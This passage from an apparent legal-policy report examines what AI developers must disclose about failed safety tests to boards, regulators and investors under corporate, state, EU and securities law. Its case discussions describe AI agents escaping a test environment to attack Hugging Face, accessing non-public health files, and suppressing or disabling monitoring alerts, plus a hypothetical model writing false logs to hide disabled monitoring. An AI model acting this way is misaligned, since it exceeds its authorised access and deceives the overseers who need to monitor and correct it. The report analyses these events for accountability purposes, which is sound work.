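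The executives' personal stakes may also differ. The chief executive in the merger example wants a pay package that shareholders won't receive, and they may get a worse price because of it. An AI executive who wants to protect the share price has the same interest as other shareholders, at least until the model hurts someone. His conflict would be more like the one in the merger example if his bonus depended on the launch date.

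The duty to tell the board probably extends to safety findings, but a plaintiff might not have the same advantages in court as in a merger case. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the board to approve its riskiest launches. An executive who hid a test result to get that approval would then have deceived the directors about a specific vote. Anthropic already requires board approval when it justifies a release largely by the danger from rival models.

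### The dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI's board was unusually free to put safety first because its directors owed shareholders no duty to increase profits. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this arrangement. In November 2023 the board fired him. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* counts three of the directors who fired him as his opponents, and two of those three then resigned.

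The dispute was partly about whether Altman had been candid with the directors, including about the company's safety processes. TIME summarises the board's explanation as a loss of confidence in him. That doesn't establish that he withheld a particular test result. His return doesn't settle whether he was candid either, because investors and staff had reasons to want him back whether or not the directors' complaint was justified.

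The events show that a board's legal power may be of little use if everyone else has a financial interest in reversing its decision. The firing threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. An employee who expected to sell shares had good reason to support whoever seemed most likely to preserve that valuation, and could also sincerely believe that Altman was the right person to run the company. A director who suspects an executive of hiding a risk must therefore consider whether the company will stay intact if the board acts.

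When Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, he told them it couldn't.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, filed in October 2026, divides control between its founders and a trust. The founders exercise their part of that control through a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and the commentator thezvi describe the main classes of shares.

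| Share | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| Class F, a single share | Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on those matters |
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
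| Class E | Employees | Votes on special matters only |

A majority of the founders directs the Class F vote, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. After the offering, each founder will also have about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote together, they will have about 61% of the total vote.

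They also have a lot of money at stake. Each will keep around 3.2% of the Class A stock in a company expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. If one founder's shares are worth $40 billion and reporting a failed test lowers the price by 1%, the holding loses $400 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If this founder keeps the pledge, charities bear $320 million of the loss and the founder bears $80 million. The pledge greatly reduces the personal incentive to hide the result, but a founder who cares about those charities may still hesitate to report it.

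The trust is meant to provide independent control. It is supposed to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile of the company that predates the public filing, calls them financially disinterested. Unlike the founders, they would not lose money if a bad test result delayed a launch. But they choose directors rather than run the company, and those directors may own shares.

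The board isn't as free of financial interests as the trust. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, a form of equity pay. A charitable fund he set up has expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million more. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Christopher Liddell, a former White House official. Financial Express lists a proposed $3 million share purchase under Liddell's name. None of this suggests that Hastings or Liddell would hide a safety finding, and a fund's charitable investment isn't the same as personal wealth.

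The trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, so Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. She is a founder, the board's chair and the chief executive's sister. Thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a specialist AI safety body.

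Anthropic has disclosed some of these tensions. It warns investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC. The company also says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, so there is not yet a similar company whose record shows how well the structure works in a serious safety dispute.

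When a test result is hidden, access to information may matter more than votes. If a manager has kept a failed test out of Anthropic's Risk Report, the trustees' independence won't help them discover it. The safety committee of OpenAI's board has a similar weakness, because its power to review decisions is of little use against a danger nobody has told it about. Either board would be better able to find hidden results if its safety committee could speak to evaluators without going through their managers.

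### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), it must balance shareholders' interests with developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

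This duty gives Anthropic's directors a clearer basis for delaying a profitable launch. Directors at an ordinary company would probably justify a delay by citing the lawsuits and lost customers that a dangerous model could bring. Anthropic's directors can also cite the danger to the public itself. Axios notes that some investors may value the shares less because of this duty.

It could also widen what executives have to report. Section 8.11 covers facts that the principal would wish to have. A board that must consider people outside the company has reason to want to know about a danger to them, even if the company would never have to pay for the harm. An executive would find it harder to argue that a finding about such a danger didn't matter to the directors.

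The balancing duty is harder to enforce. It is part of company law, so shareholders would normally enforce it, and many of them may prefer the launch to go ahead. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders to replace directors who get the balance wrong. The trust can replace a majority of the board, but it has to learn of the problem first. A user or bystander injured by a model would ordinarily have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. Directors also have wide discretion over how to balance the interests, so a plaintiff would have a stronger case if executives had hidden a danger from the directors than if the directors had known about it and decided to launch anyway.

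## What developers must tell regulators

Directors who learn of a failed safety test don't usually have to tell a regulator straight away. California and New York set short deadlines for reporting incidents, but both define an incident so narrowly that few known risks qualify. Developers disclose most other risks, if at all, in documents they publish or file on a slower schedule.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

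New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two groups. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law-firm memo, explains that New York amended the act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and neither state's law now directly forbids a dangerous launch.

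### The words that start the clock

| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
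| Both states, for imminent danger | The same developers | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

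The state penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" or specify whose discovery counts. If courts apply ordinary agency law, the company discovers an event when its safety engineer does. But a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an *incident* until someone concludes that the event meets the legal definition, which might take weeks. A manager with a conflict of interest could then push back the reporting deadline by delaying that conclusion. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because the Legislature wrote that it wanted timely reports and that courts should construe the act liberally.

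New York's wording leaves less room for delay. The 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has (quoted by the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A manager who has those facts therefore can't delay the deadline by refusing to decide whether an incident occurred.

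Suppose an engineer reads at noon on Monday that a model used inside the company has switched off its monitoring and written false log entries to hide this. On Friday, a review panel decides that the model's behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. In New York, the report could be due at noon on Thursday, before the panel has met. In California, it would be due 15 days after Monday or Friday, depending on how a court reads "discovering".

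Even New York's test applies only to facts that somebody has learned. It would cover DeMott's estate agent who saw the sawdust, but not the one who never visited the building. If monitoring software recorded the false log entries and nobody read the alert, the reporting period probably wouldn't begin in either state.

Both 24-hour rules apply only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and most kinds of incident count only if somebody has already been hurt. Until an incident occurs, neither rule requires a developer to call the police, even if it learns that an unreleased model could help a user kill people next week.

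Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

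California requires an incident report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information, according to the statute as quoted by IRMI, an insurance publisher. Neither state requires the developer to report when it first knew of the incident or who knew, so a regulator might not be able to tell from a complete report whether it arrived on time. The European Code requires more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

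### Known risks that are not incidents

To apply the definition of an incident, we first need the definition of a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

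- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A critical safety incident is then any of these four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
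- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

LawAI, a legal research group, notes that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. Illinois's law, SB 315, passed in 2026 and was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). But it doesn't widen the definition, so an event that isn't covered in California isn't covered in Illinois either.

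The definition of an incident excludes some serious dangers. If someone stole the weights of a developer's most dangerous model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as an incident until it led to a death or injury. The definition also excludes cases where a model helps criminals write malware but the criminals direct the attack themselves, because the cyberattack category covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

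A teenager's death from a chatbot's bad medical advice probably isn't a critical safety incident, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model in any obvious sense and far fewer than 50 people have been hurt. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if the states prove those claims, few of the harms would be critical safety incidents.

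A narrow definition has some advantages. An office that received every failed test from every developer might miss the few that mattered, and developers would spend time writing reports that nobody read. California's emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a rule that usually requires an injury gives little early warning. The theft of a dangerous model is rare and serious enough to report before anyone uses the model, and the European Code requires a report within five days.

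### Duties that apply without an incident

Four other duties can bring a known risk to a regulator's attention, or to the public's, before it causes harm.

First, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Failing to follow the framework can lead to the same penalty as failing to report an incident. If a framework requires staff to escalate a failed test within two days and a manager hides one for a month, the company has broken state law as well as its own rules, though a vaguer framework would make a violation harder to prove.

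Whether a developer has broken SB 53 can depend on how its own framework is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but apparently hadn't put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

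Second, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. A developer doesn't have to publish this report for a model it only uses internally or gives to an outside firm mainly for testing, because neither counts as a release.

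Third, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the only one of the four requirements through which an American regulator can learn about a dangerous model that the company hasn't released and that hasn't hurt anyone. By default, developers send the summaries every three months, so they could take nearly three months to report a result that arrives just after one summary. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

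These summaries cover only assessments the developer has made. The developer also has considerable choice over what to include in them, because of the gap in SB 53 that Charnock and colleagues identified.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. California exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so honest belief alone is not enough. A chief executive who sincerely announces that a model passed its tests, without asking whether any results are outstanding, may have acted in good faith but not reasonably.

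The European Code also requires developers to give the AI Office a report on each model before release, including how they assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The regulator is therefore supposed to receive a fairly detailed account of relevant tests even if nothing has gone wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, 2026, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, KQED reported. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this publicly the next day.

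Sources disagree on whether California law required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure rules, but LawAI considers the answer "far from clear". The three categories that require harm don't seem to apply, since the attack apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category, deception of the developer, might still apply.

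The attack arguably qualifies. The agents left an environment that was supposed to contain them, and OpenAI later described such agents as able to "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Mission Local describes the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, not whether they would deceive the company.

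The best argument against reporting is that the agents may not have deceived anyone at OpenAI, since breaking through a weak barrier isn't necessarily deceptive. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the models "rogue" because OpenAI had given them the task and the access they used. OpenAI could also argue that the attack exposed a poor test environment and did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

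The attack was arguably reportable, but a court could rule either way. If it was an incident, and the clock started on July 20, California's deadline would have been August 4. New York's law wasn't in force, but its 72-hour deadline would have been July 23. OpenAI announced the attack publicly before both dates, though a blog post isn't the same as a report to the responsible office.

An earlier starting date would make a difference. California's Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If an employee saw those signs and ignored them, the company may already have discovered an escape or learned enough to suspect one. If everybody missed them, OpenAI may have monitored its agents badly without discovering anything. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators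 agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew and when, so their reports can't settle which of these happened.

The case for a report is stronger in Europe. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, doesn't require an injury, and covers a model's whole life, including development. A five-day deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on July 25. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and OpenAI could argue that a breach of one company's systems didn't cause serious harm of that kind.

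A less famous discovery may fit the American definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The agents were in everyday use rather than in a test designed to provoke deception, and hiding alerts from a developer is much closer to deceiving it than breaking out of a test environment is. The remaining questions would be whether the agents actually did this by deceptive means and whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

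### Files in an Australian health portal

In the second event, OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). To test the reporting deadlines, assume that an agent opened files in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on June 18, and that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

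On those facts, California would probably not have required a report. Opening files without permission can seriously violate people's privacy, but it doesn't physically injure them or cause $1 billion in property damage. The deception category would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they probably wouldn't have required a report either.

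If the access had been an incident, the reporting deadlines would have depended on what OpenAI had discovered or learned, so none would have run from June 18. On September 10, OpenAI would have been within a 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access on or after August 26. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the Code's five-day deadline whichever day in August it learned of the access, because even learning on August 31 would have made the reports due by September 3 and September 5.

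The Code might well apply if the access amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. But the incident's link to Europe is weaker, because the files belonged to Australians and a violation of European data-protection law is harder to show. It could also matter whether the model was on the European market.

These laws require reports to an American state or the European AI Office, so telling Australia would not have satisfied any of them. Their incident rules also generally do not require a developer to notify the organisation whose files its agent opened. Data-breach or privacy laws may require that notice, under their own conditions.

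| Event | California, New York and Illinois definition | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable, and only under the deception category | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Access to Australian health files | Probably not reportable without evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI | Uncertain |

### The failed test in the invented case

When the manager in the invented case marks the failed test "under review", no deadline for reporting an incident is running. The evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's from Wednesday, but the failed test isn't an incident under any of these laws. The model gave dangerous answers in a test designed to find them, and it hasn't injured anyone or deceived its developer.

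The launch ten days later does create a duty if the developer is large and the test was part of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The test would be part of that assessment if, for example, the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. The transparency report should then include a summary of the assessment and its result. The developer could comply by writing that the model exceeded the limit in an early test and that more trials were under way.

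If the report left out the test, the manager might argue that an unfinished review has no result to summarise. This argument is weak, because 8 dangerous answers in 100 trials is a result, even if 1,000 trials would give a better one. If the report claimed that the model had stayed within the limit, the developer would have made a false statement. The chief executive might have approved it in good faith, without knowing about the test. But the evaluator and the manager knew, and a court could impute their knowledge to the company and find that the company had not acted in good faith. A court could also find it unreasonable to publish safety results without asking the testing team whether any were still under review.

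If the model launched and its advice injured one user, this would probably still not be a critical safety incident, because nobody would have lost control of the model and one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A pathogen release that seriously injured 60 people would be a critical safety incident if somebody had used the model's help to carry it out. New York's reporting period could then start sooner because of the earlier test, since an employee who knew that the model gave this kind of help would need fewer new facts to form a reasonable belief that it had contributed to the attack. If the first news reports linked the attack to the model, the company might have only 72 hours from then to report it.

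California's maximum penalty is small compared with what a developer could lose by delaying a launch. If a delay lowered the value of a $50 billion developer by 1%, its shareholders would lose $500 million, or 500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European maximum for a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million. A manager who cares only about the company's money and thinks regulators will find out therefore has much more reason to worry about the European fine.

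### Enforcement so far

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, calls the law's failure to cover the attack on Hugging Face a mistake (Pho, 2026). In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Fortune, 2026).

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. A group of 15 states also demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued on November 16.

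California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims under older law. The first is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. The second is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because it covers unlawful practices, plaintiffs can also use it to enforce other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Both allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but neither requires him to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident.

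OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

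OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

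Outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53's reporting system works, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised summary each year. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed few reports because few incidents met the definition, or because they failed to report some that did.

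### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress may replace the state rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would give developers with more than $500 million in revenue 15 days to notify federal and state regulators of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These deadlines match California's, but New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than the 15-day one.

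The draft's penalties were much higher than the states'. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. If a court penalized each day separately, a developer that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million in California for a single failure to report.

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. The sponsors' summary of the bill lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office said the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California,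 New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes, citing a Politico report. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline. It would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

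If Congress passes a federal reporting rule, developers may not have to prepare separate reports for every government. California and New York both let their regulators accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal incident report when they file it.

Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will expire when it ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so Trahan's version is a more likely starting point than the bill she and Obernolte introduced in July.

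## What developers must tell investors and users

Under American law, a failed safety test can create duties to a developer's investors and users even if the developer need not report it to any regulator. Investors can usually sue only if the company misled them, so a developer can often withhold a bad result from them. An injured user, however, may be able to sue because the developer gave no warning, even if it never made a false statement.

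### Facts that matter to investors

Securities law covers only material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 1% chance that a flaw will halve a developer's share price lowers the expected price by 0.5%, which many investors would ignore, while a 40% chance lowers it by 20%.

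Evidence of a risk can be material to investors even if it is inconclusive. Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy, and doctors told the company that some patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx argued that investors didn't need to know because the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), partly because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. The manager in the invented case therefore couldn't call 8 dangerous answers in 100 trials immaterial just because the true rate might be under the limit. He would have a better argument if the model were a minor product whose failure would barely affect the developer's value.

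### Silence and half-truths

A company can usually keep even a material fact secret. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court considered how the rule applies to a company that says nothing.

Macquarie owned terminals that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type. In 2016, an international body adopted a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. In February 2018, Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage space, and its shares fell about 41%. Investors alleged that it had never told them how much of its storage business depended on high-sulphur oil, and argued that it had broken a separate regulation that requires companies to discuss known trends.

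The court held unanimously that investors can't sue under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements just because a company broke that regulation by pure silence. The investors had to identify something Macquarie said that the omission made misleading. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

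If the developer in the invented case publishes nothing about its model's safety, investors have no claim of this kind. If it announces that the model "did well on most of our safety tests" and leaves out the 8 dangerous answers, the announcement could be accurate but misleading. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor relies on them. A specific statement that the model stayed within its limit is much riskier for the developer.

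A few events require a prompt announcement. If a listed American company suffers a cybersecurity incident, it must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material and, if so, disclose it within four business days of that decision. The theft of a model's weights would probably qualify, but a failed safety test wouldn't.

By contrast, a company whose shares trade in the European Union must generally publish price-sensitive inside information as soon as possible. It may wait to protect a legitimate interest, provided the information stays confidential and doesn't contradict what the company last told the public on the subject. Since June 2026, companies haven't had to announce the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, and a developer might try to argue that a result "under review" is one of those steps.

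### When a company is liable without intent

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that document misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable for a false statement even if everyone involved believed it. Its directors and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly.

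Suppose the developer incorrectly states in its registration statement that the model stayed within the limit. Investors suing under section 11 wouldn't have to prove what the evaluator or her manager knew. The company would be liable even if the manager had deceived the chief executive.

What a company knew can matter when investors complain that it failed to disclose a risk. In *Silverstrand v. AMAG* (2013), a drug company sold new shares without telling investors about 23 reports of serious side effects it had already received. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim proceed, but it required facts suggesting that the company knew of the risk when it sold the shares. An investor might need imputation to show that a developer knew what its testers knew. The separate regulation on trends covers only those "known" to management, so an evaluator's knowledge may not be enough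 for a claim under it.

### How courts find a company's scienter

A Rule 10b-5 claim requires scienter as well as a misleading statement. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), investors must allege facts that make fraud at least as likely an explanation as any innocent one. Unusually large share sales by executives can help them by suggesting a motive.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's. In the table, the developer's chief executive tells investors that the model passed and believes it, while the manager hides the failed test.

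| Court | Whose state of mind counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth and Eleventh Circuits | People who made or approved the statement, or supplied information for it | The claim fails unless the manager supplied the safety information |
| Sixth Circuit | The same people, and senior managers or directors who recklessly tolerated the falsehood | The same, unless someone senior ignored warnings about it |
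| Second and Seventh Circuits | Sometimes the company as a whole, if the falsehood is so dramatic that someone senior must have known | One hidden test is probably not dramatic enough |
| Ninth Circuit | Mainly senior officers who control the company | The claim probably fails, because the chief executive didn't know |

The Seventh Circuit's example of a dramatic falsehood is General Motors announcing that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. Investors wouldn't need to name the person who lied, because someone in charge would have noticed an error that large. A developer might be in a similar position if it announced a clean safety record after its models had broken into hundreds of outside systems.

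*Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) more closely resembles the invented case. Investors claimed that a maker of surgical gowns had lied about their quality, and cited employees who knew that gowns had failed tests. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because the investors hadn't connected what those employees knew to the people responsible for the company's statements. An evaluator's knowledge may therefore count as the company's in a dispute with a customer but not be enough to establish the company's scienter for securities fraud.

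These rules make the paperwork behind a public statement important. If the manager sends the investor relations team a summary that omits the failed test, he has supplied information for the statement, and several courts could treat his intent to deceive as the company's. If nobody asked him for a summary, the company has a better defence, although asking the testing team might have uncovered the result.

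### The software flaw at Google

*In re Alphabet* (2021) shows how a warning about the future can become a half-truth. This account follows the investors' complaint, which the Ninth Circuit had to accept as true at that stage. In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had let outside developers collect private profile data since 2015. Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it couldn't establish how much data the developers had taken.

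Google's legal and policy staff described the problem in a memo. They warned that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention and draw comparisons with Facebook, which was then in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, read the memo and approved a decision not to tell the public.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors in its annual report that privacy and security failures could damage its business. In April and July 2018, it filed quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October.

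The trial court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit reversed much of that decision. It held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. Alphabet had repaired the flaw before filing the reports, but the judges thought users could still lose trust in the company. They inferred that Pichai had told Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive, about the flaw, and they treated Page's state of mind as the company's. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, so no jury decided whether the executives had meant to deceive anyone.

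The case helps investors most when bad news reached the top, as in the two OpenAI employees' account of their email about monitoring, and much less when a manager stopped it lower down. The legal principle is also not settled nationwide. In a 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors don't read risk factors as descriptions of the present. The Supreme Court heard a similar case about Facebook in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

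### Risks and events in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it filed a public version on October 26. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 for SpaceX. Under the reasoning in *In re Alphabet*, however, the length matters less than whether Anthropic made clear which events had already happened.

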